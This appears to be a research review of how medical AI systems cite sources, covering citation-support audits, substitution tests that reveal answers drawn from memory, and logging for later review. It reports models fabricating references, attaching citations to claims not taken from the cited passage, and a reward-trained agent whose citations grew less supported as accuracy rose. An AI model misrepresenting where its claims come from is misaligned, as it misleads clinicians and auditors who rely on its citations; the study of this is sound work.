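Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025) made an early measurement in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, testing GPT-4o with web search among other systems. The cited sources did not support about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. Physicians in the NYU Langone study had graded these summaries about the same as OpenEvidence's answers. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, which both June studies had also used, to Google over three days in September 2026. Google returned an Overview for 96.4% of the questions. The team divided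 the Overviews into 24,060 statements, treating each paragraph or bullet point as one statement because Google attaches citations at that level.

Most of the judgments came from HallOumi, a classifier that estimates the probability that a document supports a given sentence. The team's software cut each cited page into overlapping sections, and a sentence passed if HallOumi gave at least one section a 50% or higher probability of supporting it. A statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences did, so a bullet point with one supported sentence and one unsupported one would pass. A sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail even if each page supported its part, because no single section would contain both facts.

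| Type of statement | Number | Share of all statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cited, and a cited page supports it | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited, but no cited page supports it | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Cited, but support unclear because a page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Heading or conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

The support rate, calculated from only the first two rows, is 47.1%. That figure is too low because HallOumi marks fewer statements as supported than people do. Two human coders judged 100 statements between them and considered 67 supported. HallOumi marked 51 of those 67 (76.1%) as supported, along with three (9.1%) of the 33 that the coders considered unsupported.

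These two error rates allow a correction. If the true share of supported statements is *p*, HallOumi should pass 76.1% of that share and 9.1% of the remainder:

0.471 = 0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives an estimate that 56.7% of the checkable cited statements had support. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, mainly because the correction depends on only 100 statements. The two coders also judged different statements, so their rate of agreement is unknown.

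Even the 56.7% figure overstates how much of the Overviews an auditor could trace to a supporting source, because it leaves out statements with no citation. The Overviews contained 19,789 statements, excluding headings and conversation. After the same correction, about 35% of those had a citation to a page that supported them. If every unreadable page had also supported its statement, the share would rise to about 48%.

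Some of the unsupported statements were instructions. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake. None of the pages it cited contained that advice.

Overall, 9.4% of Overviews cited no source, but the share was 17.6% for the questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk, where citations would have been most useful. Part of this difference is due to length, since HealthBench includes long, multi-part conversations that few people would type into Google. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, 7.5% of high-risk Overviews had no source. The support rate for these shorter questions was similar to that for the full set, at 49.9% before correction compared with 47.1%.

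Agnoli and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade the Overviews against rubrics that physicians wrote. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, including 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. For 2,065 Overviews, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those Overviews made such a claim.

Accuracy and citation support were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Overviews without citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2%). One possible reason is that Gemini generated the answers largely from what it learned in training and the citations were added afterward, which a citation check can't detect. Another is that the scores weren't suited to finding a connection, because omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost, and a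 citation check can't find an omission. Whatever the reason, a hospital can't use a system's support rate as a stand-in for its accuracy and has to measure both.

Mismatches between the Overviews' statements and the pages they cited were a more common problem than poor sources. The Overviews cited commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline more than ordinary search results did, but the differences in page quality were small. An allow-list would not obviously fix the mismatches, because Gemini could just as easily attach an unsupported instruction to a page from the Mayo Clinic.

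### Citations from a fixed corpus

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt that bad citations come mainly from bad websites, and therefore that a curated corpus would almost eliminate them. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (updated December 2026), they built a conventional RAG system on a fixed collection of medical texts and asked it 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, and 18 medical experts made 80,482 judgments about the passages and answers.

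For each question, the experts had a list of about ten facts that an adequate answer had to include. They called a passage relevant if it contained at least one. Although everything in the corpus was medical, only 21.8% of the 16 passages that the system retrieved for each question were relevant on average, and for 31% of the questions none were. Together, the retrieved passages covered 40.7% of the necessary facts.

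Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited and 43.0% of those that Llama cited were relevant. Both models also left more than half of the relevant passages uncited.

Some references, 11.1% of GPT-4o's and 34.5% of Llama's, did not come from the retrieved passages. The researchers looked up a subset of these and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed. So most of GPT-4o's were real publications, which it had presumably memorized in training. Parametric memory can therefore get into an answer even when its sources are supposed to be restricted.

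This failure is easy to prevent. Software can compare every reference in an answer with the list of retrieved passages and delete any that don't match. January Mirror's reviewer made a similar check. A web-search system can apply the same filter if it keeps a list of the pages it opened, so the method doesn't require a closed corpus.

Relevance in this study differs from citation support. A passage could support the sentence it was attached to and still count as irrelevant because that sentence did not state a necessary fact. A passage could also contain a necessary fact but be attached to the wrong sentence. The 41.3% is therefore not a support rate, but it does show that a reviewer who opened GPT-4o's citations would, more often than not, have found nothing essential to the question.

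Kim and colleagues make a second comparison between citations and correctness. GPT-4o's statements were factual 97.1% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when they cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%. GPT-4o, the stronger model, was nearly always right either way, so an irrelevant citation was only a weak sign that its statement was false. This fits what Agnoli and colleagues found with a different system and measure.

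A much smaller corpus seems to help, but the choice of model still matters a lot. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) used a single document, the 156-page German guideline on oral cavity cancer. Five models answered the same 50 questions, first without the guideline and then with the five passages from it that a search had ranked highest. Each model was compared with itself, so differences in ability between models could not produce the effect.

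The share of grounded citations, meaning citations that led to a real place in the retrieved text, rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%. The final figures are more informative than the increase. A model that has received no passages can't cite a place in them, as the team acknowledges, so any successful citation would have produced an increase. GPT-5 reached 89%, DeepSeek-V3.2 65%, GPT-OSS-120B 59%, Mistral Small 3.2 52% and Qwen3-Next-80B 51%, although all five worked with the same guideline, search software and instructions. The right section was among the five retrieved passages about 92% of the time, so poor retrieval can explain only a small part of the shortfall. The rest presumably comes from how well each model handles citations, which no choice of corpus would change.

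Vollmer and colleagues calculated groundedness from the system's logs and their own map of which sections answered which questions, so no person or model had to judge each answer. The figure is therefore repeatable, but it doesn't measure whether the cited section supports the claim. An answer could misstate a recommendation, give the right section number and still count as grounded.

Three surgeons also scored the study's answers without being told which ones had used the guideline. The team had removed all citations to keep the surgeons from finding out, but when asked to guess, they identified the right group 98.5% of the time. Their scores may therefore reflect what they expected of an answer with guideline access. They gave one system an average of 3.80 out of 5 in the original round and 4.78 in the later one, and the team attributes the increase partly to such expectations.

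Because of this, Vollmer and colleagues gave more weight to a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, which graded the answers without information about how the system had produced them. It found invented or contradictory content in 42% of answers without the guideline and 4% of answers with it, and the rate fell in all five models. Claude's grades are not fully independent, since the team had validated them against the same three surgeons, but bias alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold drop. The failed blinding does not affect the groundedness figures, which involved no raters.

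The accuracy benefit was large for the weaker models and small or uncertain for the two strongest. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested their improved retrieval on nine models. The two best models were no more accurate with it than without retrieval. As models improve, the main reason to give them a corpus may therefore be that it gives readers sources to check, and how much that helps depends on how well the citations support the answers.

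### Real references attached to wrong answers

OpenEvidence does very well on the simplest test of a citation, whether the source exists. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compared five systems on questions about surgery for hypospadias, a condition in which a boy's urethra opens in the wrong place. Two reviewers looked up every reference. All 47 of OpenEvidence's references were real and complete enough to find. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39, and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of its 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 mentioned guidelines too vaguely for a reader to identify the document.

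An answer can cite a real source and still be wrong. Jessica Bergsbaken of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and her colleagues asked OpenEvidence specific drug-therapy questions and found mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. On a question about managing a miscarriage, it summarized research that did not apply, according to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). Their paper also found inaccuracies in how OpenEvidence summarizes its sources. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a group of Wisconsin health librarians, calls this a problem that earlier research had "largely overlooked".

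These examples don't show how often errors occur. Other pharmacists have reported better results for OpenEvidence. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes two studies. In one, OpenEvidence made a single mistake on the dosing of long-acting antipsychotic injections and was 95% accurate, compared with 40% for ChatGPT. In the other, OpenEvidence scored highest of five chatbots on 30 questions that drug information pharmacists had already answered, though the pharmacists' own answers scored higher still. Both studies assessed the quality of answers, but neither reports how often OpenEvidence's sources support its statements, which is a serious gap for such a widely used product.

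The miscarriage example shows why such errors are hard to catch. The research was real and came from a respectable index, and a hurried doctor would have seen a proper reference. *Evidence-like error and physician responsibility in retrieval-augmented clinical artificial intelligence* (Di Bello and Angioni, 2026) calls it "citation laundering" when a genuine source doesn't support the claim attached to it. Its example is a cited paragraph that discusses the right drug but not the use the answer recommends.

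They also describe how the fault can arise even when the search finds the right document. RAG systems usually store documents in short pieces. If one piece gives a dose and the next gives the contraindications, the model may receive only the first. The model may also change "may be considered" to "is recommended". In both cases the citation leads to the right page, and a reader who glances at it will see the drug and the dose and probably read no further.

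Harada (2026), in *Detecting Citation Veneer in Guideline-Grounded Clinical and Public Health Large Language Model*, uses the broader term "citation veneer" for answers that look well sourced but contain incorrect, incomplete or unsupported content. Harada's scoring grid records separately whether the answer is correct and whether the cited source supports it. Combining the two gives four possibilities:

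| | Source supports the answer | Source does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Sound and traceable | Right, but the citation is no help |
| **Answer is wrong** | Passes a citation check anyway | A citation check should catch it |

Only the lower left cell of the grid is marked "veneer." An answer belongs there when it accurately repeats an outdated source, or when it accurately repeats one sentence but omits a condition that changes its meaning. Some of January Mirror's wrong answers almost certainly belong there too. A curated corpus may reduce these errors by excluding bad sources, but checking citations more carefully won't find them, because the checker has to know the right answer.

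The categories in Harada's paper are useful, but its figures for how often veneer occurred are not evidence about real products. The main test used 120 questions about a fictional guideline and scripted answers rather than a live model's output, and one person did all the scoring.

Di Bello and Angioni also argue that physicians are more likely to miss the mistakes of a closed, curated system, because they stay wary of a general chatbot but relax when a professional-looking tool cites journals. This is an opinion paper with no experiment, and Di Bello works for the publisher Wiley. Their idea is plausible, though, and would fit the jump in OpenEvidence's verifiability ratings when physicians could see its references.

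A test from outside medicine suggests that newer models still overstate what a source contains. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three current tools the full text of 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. All three tools correctly identified the 18 articles in which the pattern was an important part of the argument. The other 84 mentioned it only in passing, but the tools wrongly classed between 40% and 79% of these mentions as substantial. The corpus was closed, complete and correct, so the errors could not have come from the search or the sources. A clinical system that made the same mistake would cite a paper for a finding that the paper only mentions.

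### Why nobody can rank these results

Placed side by side, the main results look like a league table.

| Study | System | What counted as a success | Judge | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with web search | Source supports the statement | Automated pipeline, checked by doctors | About 70% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google's AI Overviews | Cited page supports the statement | Classifier, corrected against two coders | 56.7% |
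| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o with a fixed medical corpus | Cited passage contains a fact the answer needed | Medical experts | 41.3% |
| Vollmer and colleagues | GPT-5 with one guideline | Citation leads to a real place in the retrieved text | Calculation from logs | 89% |

GPT-4o's scores of about 70% on the open web and 41.3% on a fixed corpus are not evidence that closed systems are less auditable. The first is the share of statements that a source supported, the second is the share of passages that contained an essential fact, and the questions were different too. Comparing GPT-5's 89% with Google's 56.7% to argue the opposite would be just as misleading.

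Results vary widely even for a single product. Agnoli and colleagues mention two other audits of Google's AI Overviews. One, published by the *New York Times* in April 2026, used the same classifier and found support for 67% of statements. The other found that 11% of claims lacked support, but its questions were simpler and not medical, and its judge was a general-purpose model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. Estimates of support therefore range from 57% to 89%, a spread as large as any difference one might hope to detect between closed and open systems.

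### An experiment that would allow a comparison

A fair test would use one model and change only where its passages come from. The model would answer each question three times: from a frozen corpus, from a live search limited to an allow-list, and from an unrestricted live search. The instructions would stay the same. The number and length of the passages would too, because a model given whole web pages has a harder task than one given five short extracts.

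Researchers have already used most parts of this test. Vollmer and colleagues held each model constant while they added a guideline. The Düsseldorf neurologists changed only which sites a search could reach. Al Kalbani and colleagues ran two AI agents with and without a university library login, and with the login, the number of relevant articles one of them found rose from 42 to 82. That result suggests the test should also control for access to paywalled articles. If the closed corpus includes the full text of journals and the web search can't get past their paywalls, the test will partly measure the effect of subscriptions.

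To avoid the biases of the earlier comparisons, the questions should come from doctors who use several different products rather than from documents in the corpus.

The software should save the text of each page when the model retrieves it, so that evaluators don't have to exclude statements because a cited page can't be read later. Agnoli and colleagues had to fetch the cited pages themselves and could not read about 12% of them, which probably biased their support rate upward. When one of a statement's cited pages was unreadable, they counted the statement if another cited page supported it and excluded it otherwise, so they excluded only statements that might have been unsupported. Counting all 2,618 excluded statements as unsupported would lower the uncorrected rate from 47.1% to 38.8%, and counting them all as supported would raise it to 56.5%.

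Two people should judge each statement in a sample, seeing only the statement and the cited passage, without site or product names. A classifier could then judge the remaining statements, with a correction like the one for HallOumi. Judges should get fewer clues about the system from one statement and passage than Vollmer's surgeons got from full answers, but the researchers should still ask the judges to guess which system each pair came from. If they often guess correctly, readers should be cautious about the result.

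The score should cover every factual statement, including those without citations. Otherwise a system could improve its score by citing less. Researchers should also report how many questions each system declined to answer, because a closed system that refuses the difficult ones may be left with statements that are easier to support.

None of this requires a very large study. To tell 70% support from 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each arm would need about 290 statements if they were independent. But statements in the same answer tend to be supported or unsupported together. With about six factual statements per answer, as in Google's Overviews, and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number doubles to about 580, or just under 100 questions per arm. Hosseinian and colleagues used more questions than that to test January Mirror.

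Commercial products would be harder to include. Outsiders can't run OpenEvidence's corpus with GPT-5.5 or connect UpToDate Expert AI to the open web, so only the makers could run the full experiment on their own systems. Independent researchers could still ask the finished products the same questions and have the same people judge the citations. Hospitals could then see which product's citations best support its answers, but the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the model.

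## Did the cited source actually produce the answer?

A citation check can show that a passage supports a claim, but not that the model got the claim from that passage. Even with a fixed corpus, the model may be answering from what it learned in training. Researchers test this by altering the retrieved passages and seeing whether the answer or its citation changes.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

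In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguished correct citations from faithful ones, which earlier work had often confused. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the retrieved document also had a causal effect on what the model wrote. They use "post-rationalization" for cases where the model answers from memory and then finds a document that fits.

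In their example, one retrieved document states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and another that Berlin has the best nightlife. Citing the first document for the capital is correct even if the model answered from memory, but the citation is faithful only if the model used the document to produce the answer. A model that only matches the word "Berlin" may cite the nightlife document instead, which an ordinary citation check would catch.

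Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a citation is faithful, changing the relevant fact in the document should change the answer, or at least what the model bases it on, and adding irrelevant text should not change which document the model cites. They tested the second prediction on Command R+, a large model that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers. They copied short phrases from its answers into other documents and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked it at random, and in 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had not cited the first time.

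### Changing a number and asking again

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the first prediction, which bears more directly on where an answer came from. To illustrate their method, suppose a doctor asks a closed-evidence system at what level of kidney function to halve a drug's dose.

1. The tester asks the question normally. The retrieved guideline gives a threshold of 30 mL per minute, and the system answers "below 30" with a citation to the guideline.
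2. The tester looks for a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, which here is 30. If the question also contains it, the tester drops the case, because the model could copy the number from there.
3. The tester replaces the value with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles. The threshold is now 45.
4. The tester asks the same question again with the edited passages.
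5. If the answer is now 45, the model relied on the passages. If it is still 30, the model must have used its memory, because 30 is no longer anywhere in the prompt. If the answer contains both numbers or neither, the tester normally sets the case aside as undetermined.

The rate is the number of answers from memory divided by the number of decided cases. If 100 questions produced 82 answers with the false value, 8 with the original value and 10 that were undetermined, the rate would be 8/90, or about 9%.

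Abbas and colleagues ran the test on six models, using 800 general-knowledge questions with passages from Wikipedia. The values were numbers, often years.

| Model | Claims from memory | 95% confidence interval | Memory claims with a citation | Passage-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 44% | 53% |
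| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 94% | 98% |

The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The two smallest models often gave no citations. The other four attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so readers could learn almost nothing about where a claim came from by checking whether it had a citation.

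Larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more often, perhaps because they had memorized more. The researchers checked which values Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages. Among those values, 13.2% of claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% among the rest. Even so, the model followed the edited passages for 191 of the 220 values it could have produced without them. If the same pattern holds in medicine, the riskiest facts are the widely repeated ones, such as a threshold that appeared in every textbook for twenty years before a guideline changed it.

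### How much the result depends on the edit

Both models answered from memory more often when the false date was further from the true one. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 4.6% of cases when the dates were two to five years apart, 8.2% at the standard distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. Ignoring a passage that dates the iPhone to 1967 is arguably reasonable, so large edits partly measure how well a model rejects implausible claims. Small edits give a better estimate of how often memory overrides a believable source.

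An earlier experiment found the same pattern with drug doses. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 249 dosing questions from UpToDate's drug pages and changed the doses on those pages to values from a tenth to ten times the true dose. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but changed its answer to UpToDate's figure of 30 mg when the prompt included the correct page. It also accepted a false dose of 45 mg, but answered 20 mg when the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. GPT-4 followed the supplied text more often when the prompt strictly forbade the use of prior knowledge than when it allowed reasonable judgment.

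Leftover copies of the original value can also distort the result. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the body of each passage but not its title. A model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test would wrongly count the answer as coming from memory. The researchers found the mistake when human judges disagreed with the automatic labels. After they edited the titles and dropped questions that contained the original value, the rate of answers counted as coming from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Clinical documents would need even more care, because a guideline may repeat one threshold in its summary, a table and a flowchart.

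Qwen2.5-14B also gave a kind of answer that the test was not designed to find. In about a quarter of its answers, it gave both the false value and the one from its memory, and warned that the source looked wrong. The researchers counted these answers as passage-based. Leaving them out would have raised the model's rate from 13.3% to 20%. This may be the most useful kind of answer for a doctor, since it reports the source accurately and gives a reason to check it.

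### Why support checkers missed it

Asking every question twice doubles the work, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a less demanding way to spot claims made from memory. They tried four standard support checkers, which do the same job as HallOumi. The checkers averaged 0.53 across the six models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Abbas and colleagues say this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use. If the guideline does give 30, the answer "below 30" will pass a support check whether the model took the number from the guideline or from memory.

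It doesn't explain the experimental result, because the checkers were given the edited passages. An answer of 30 that cited a passage now containing 45 should have failed. With Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage that contained the answer's value, whereas 96.5% of the passage-based answers with citations did. A plain text search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the main checker gave the answers from memory a higher average support score. So the experiment mostly shows that these checkers fail to detect changed numbers, which would be a serious fault in a tool for checking doses.

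The best alternative, which compared the model's word probabilities with and without the passages, scored 0.79. That is still too weak to use as a warning, since more than half of the claims it flagged would have been false alarms.

### How a model decides where to put a citation

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B add a citation. They gave the model each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied parts of its internal state from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to open a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence.

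One question was about the capital of Uganda. The model's early layers detected that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, later layers passed this signal along, and the final layers used it to produce a citation. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited the document. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citation may be determined by a process that runs alongside answering and relies largely on matching names.

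The researchers could also make the model cite more or less often. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were right. A developer could presumably do something similar through training, raising a product's citation rate without making its answers depend more on the sources. The study covers a single small model, mainly with one short document per question. It did not trace how the model forms its answers, so it can't show that answering and citing are fully separate.

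Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that adding a few words to a passage can make a model cite it instead of another. They asked Qwen2.5-7B who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then pasted four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger passage was still in the prompt.

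Khan and Bhuyan used a version of the Wallat test with an added control, a run without the pasted words. The control makes a large difference in one condition, where they pasted the words into a passage that the answer already cited for something else. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time with the pasted words, but every time without them. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for a similar condition with no control, so their figure is hard to interpret.

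In the main condition, where the answer had not previously cited the passage, the citation moved for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions. Khan and Bhuyan summarize this as roughly one in seven, but the pooled figure, 145 of 1,123, is closer to one in eight. On a fourth set, based on web text, the citation moved for only 2.9% of claims.

They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model using reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents mainly for correct final answers. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and one, R-Search, was slightly worse on the web-text questions. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The researchers turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same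 five passages, so the agents might behave differently in normal use.

A citation that moves does not prove that the answer came from memory. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right passage and then attached the wrong number. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the cartoon passage did contain the words after the edit, so a model told to answer from the passages arguably followed its instructions. Their test shows that citations can follow surface wording, but the substitution test is better evidence of where the answer came from.

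### Evidence from medical questions

These rates can't be applied to OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI. Apart from Command R+, the models in the citation tests were small, and the questions covered general knowledge. Prompts also affect the rates. In the substitution test, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four. But the tests do show what can happen under closed-evidence conditions, because the passages came from fixed collections and Khan and Bhuyan instructed the models to use only those passages.

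*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) comes closer to clinical use. Its agent searched a fixed collection of about 12,000 guidelines and drug labels, along with research abstracts and a medical database. When the researchers rewarded the agent only for correct answers, its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation or an unsupported one rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. When they then replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text, accuracy fell by only 5 points, so the agent had been getting most of its answers without the evidence it appeared to use.

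A second version of the reward gave the agent credit for a correct answer only if every claim cited evidence that a separate model judged to support it. Missing and unsupported citations fell to 4.7% of claims with no loss of accuracy. Irrelevant evidence now lowered the agent's score by 17 points, which suggests that it had come to depend more on what it retrieved. Chen and colleagues caution that their reward enforces support but can't guarantee that the evidence influenced the answer.

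A model can also follow its sources too closely. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions and clinical trial reports from published medical reviews, after replacing the real treatment with, for example, a made-up word, a bowling ball or mustard gas. The models mostly gave confident answers based on the altered evidence, and telling them to be skeptical helped only a little. Faithfulness makes an answer easier to audit but doesn't make it safe, because a perfectly faithful system would repeat every error in its corpus.

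None of these medical experiments is quite the test a hospital would want. *ClashEval* changed individual doses but did not examine citations, Chen and colleagues replaced whole passages, and Mo and colleagues changed the treatment in both the question and the evidence. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a test that also falls short. Researchers changed facts about the patient but not the guideline, so a model that had memorized the guideline could pass without reading it.

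### Making answers depend on their sources

The most direct remedy is verbatim extraction, in which the system shows sentences copied from the source and software confirms that each one appears word for word in the stored document. If the guideline's threshold changes from 30 to 45, the quotation has to change, regardless of what the model learned in training. That training could still influence which sentence the model selects, and a quotation can mislead if it leaves out an exception in the next line. Doctors also often need an answer that combines several documents, which a list of quotations does not provide.

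A looser approach is to choose the supporting sentences first and then have a model write an answer from those alone. The model can still draw on what it learned in training, so software should compare every number, unit and drug name in the answer with the chosen sentences and block any that don't match. The results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that even this crude check would catch most numbers from training that *conflict* with the source, the ones most likely to hurt a patient. It would not detect changes in the strength of a recommendation, such as "consider" becoming "recommend".

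Makers can also push the model itself toward the retrieved text. *FIDES* (2026) presents a way to do this while the model is writing, without relying on instructions alone. But the push works just as well when the text is wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that one such method, AdaCAD, scored second-highest of the methods compared when documents were correct, but 12 points below an ordinary model when researchers had altered them. This favors a well-curated corpus or a good allow-list over the unrestricted web, because a maker can more safely force a model to follow documents that are usually right.

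None of these remedies measures how often a finished product still answers from memory, so makers should also run substitution tests routinely and after every change of model or prompt, using a separate copy of the system. The false values should be plausible, like 45 in place of 30, and the tester should edit every copy of the original. A few hundred decided cases would give a useful estimate. Abbas and colleagues had 426 for Qwen2.5-7B, and their 95% interval ran from 6.0% to 11.2%.

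A fixed corpus makes such tests easier, but they don't require one. The maker of a closed system can mark every dose and threshold in advance, find the duplicates, and reuse the same questions for each new model. The maker of an open system can save the text of each page when the system retrieves it, edit the saved copy and ask again. Live search has to be off for the second run, or the model could find the original value online, much as Abbas's models found it in the titles. Web pages are also messier, and two models may retrieve different pages for the same question, so comparing versions takes more work. In both cases the tester must be able to change the passages that reach the model, so customers of clinical products generally can't run these tests themselves.

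## Can a reviewer later reconstruct the evidence behind an answer?

Besides allowing substitution tests, a saved copy of each retrieved page may be the only way to find out, after a patient comes to harm, what the page said when the system answered the doctor's question. Replay doesn't require the system to produce the same answer again. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The reviewer needs the evidence and settings behind the original answer, and a fixed corpus supplies only some of them.

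| What the reviewer needs | Does a fixed corpus supply it? |
|---|---|
| The exact question and any patient details sent with it | No |
| The text of the sources on that day | Yes if the corpus is a frozen snapshot, otherwise only if the maker keeps old versions |
| The retrieved passages, in ranked order | Only if the maker also keeps the search index and its settings |
| The full prompt, including the maker's instructions | No |
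| The model's version and settings | No |
| The answer and citations that the doctor saw | No |

A complete log would give a reviewer everything needed to reconstruct the evidence from either kind of system. A fixed corpus helps most when the log is incomplete, because a reviewer who knows the question and the date can at least search the same documents again. This is no longer possible once editors revise the corpus without keeping the old text, and UpToDate's editors revise theirs continually.

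Models also change or disappear. *Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from ChatGPT with answers from the same models through OpenAI's API. The API offered one model, GPT-5.3 Instant, only under a name ending in "latest", which can refer to a different version after each update. The other, GPT-5.4, had a dated version in the API but was no longer available in ChatGPT by August 2026, four months after the first tests. ChatGPT also adds instructions that OpenAI doesn't fully document, so rerunning a question through the API doesn't recreate what a ChatGPT user saw. A closed-evidence product built on another company's model could have the same problems, even if its maker preserved the corpus.

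### Snapshots and versioned records

Unlike the commercial products described so far, the system in *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* (Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues, 2025) uses a frozen snapshot. On March 2, 2025, the researchers downloaded the archive of StatPearls, a free, peer-reviewed clinical reference, as 9,559 files totaling about 1.5 gigabytes. Their software removed non-clinical text, split the rest into overlapping pieces and indexed them for search. When the system receives a patient's record, GPT-4.1 lists possible diagnoses, the software retrieves the four closest pieces for each one, and GPT-4.1 writes a management plan that cites them.

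The team published the search settings and sample code, so a reviewer with the same archive could rebuild most of the system. However, the citations link to the StatPearls website rather than to the saved copy. If StatPearls revises an article, a reader who follows the link will see text that the system didn't have. Retrieval also depends on a list of diagnoses that GPT-4.1 generates anew each time, so the same patient record could lead to different passages on two runs even if the corpus hadn't changed. A log would have to include that list. The cleaning step removed publishing details and reference sections, so a reviewer who wanted the studies behind an article would have to go back to the original archive.

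Sarvari and colleagues ran 21 cases of their own three times each, and an automated judge passed 62 of the 63 plans. The remaining plan had two citations in the wrong order. This is good evidence that the plans were consistently acceptable to the judge, but it doesn't show that the three runs of a case retrieved the same passages or recommended the same treatment.

Versioned records suit a changing corpus because they preserve each document's history, whereas a snapshot preserves a single date. Zhao and colleagues used versioned records in the November 2026 benchmark that tested OpenEvidence on laboratory reports. Their corpus held about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, standards and textbooks. Physicians linked each medical claim in the scoring criteria to a record of the source document's issuing organization, title, year and version, along with the exact supporting text. Where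 relevant, the record also gave the patient population, unit of measurement, threshold and region.

If a guideline changes, the team can find and recheck every criterion that depends on the old version, though they have not yet tried this across successive versions. The records document how the benchmark scores answers, but not what OpenEvidence retrieved to produce them. In a clinical product, the same kind of record would let a reviewer read the old edition's wording, and a log of record numbers would let them find the other answers that had used that edition.

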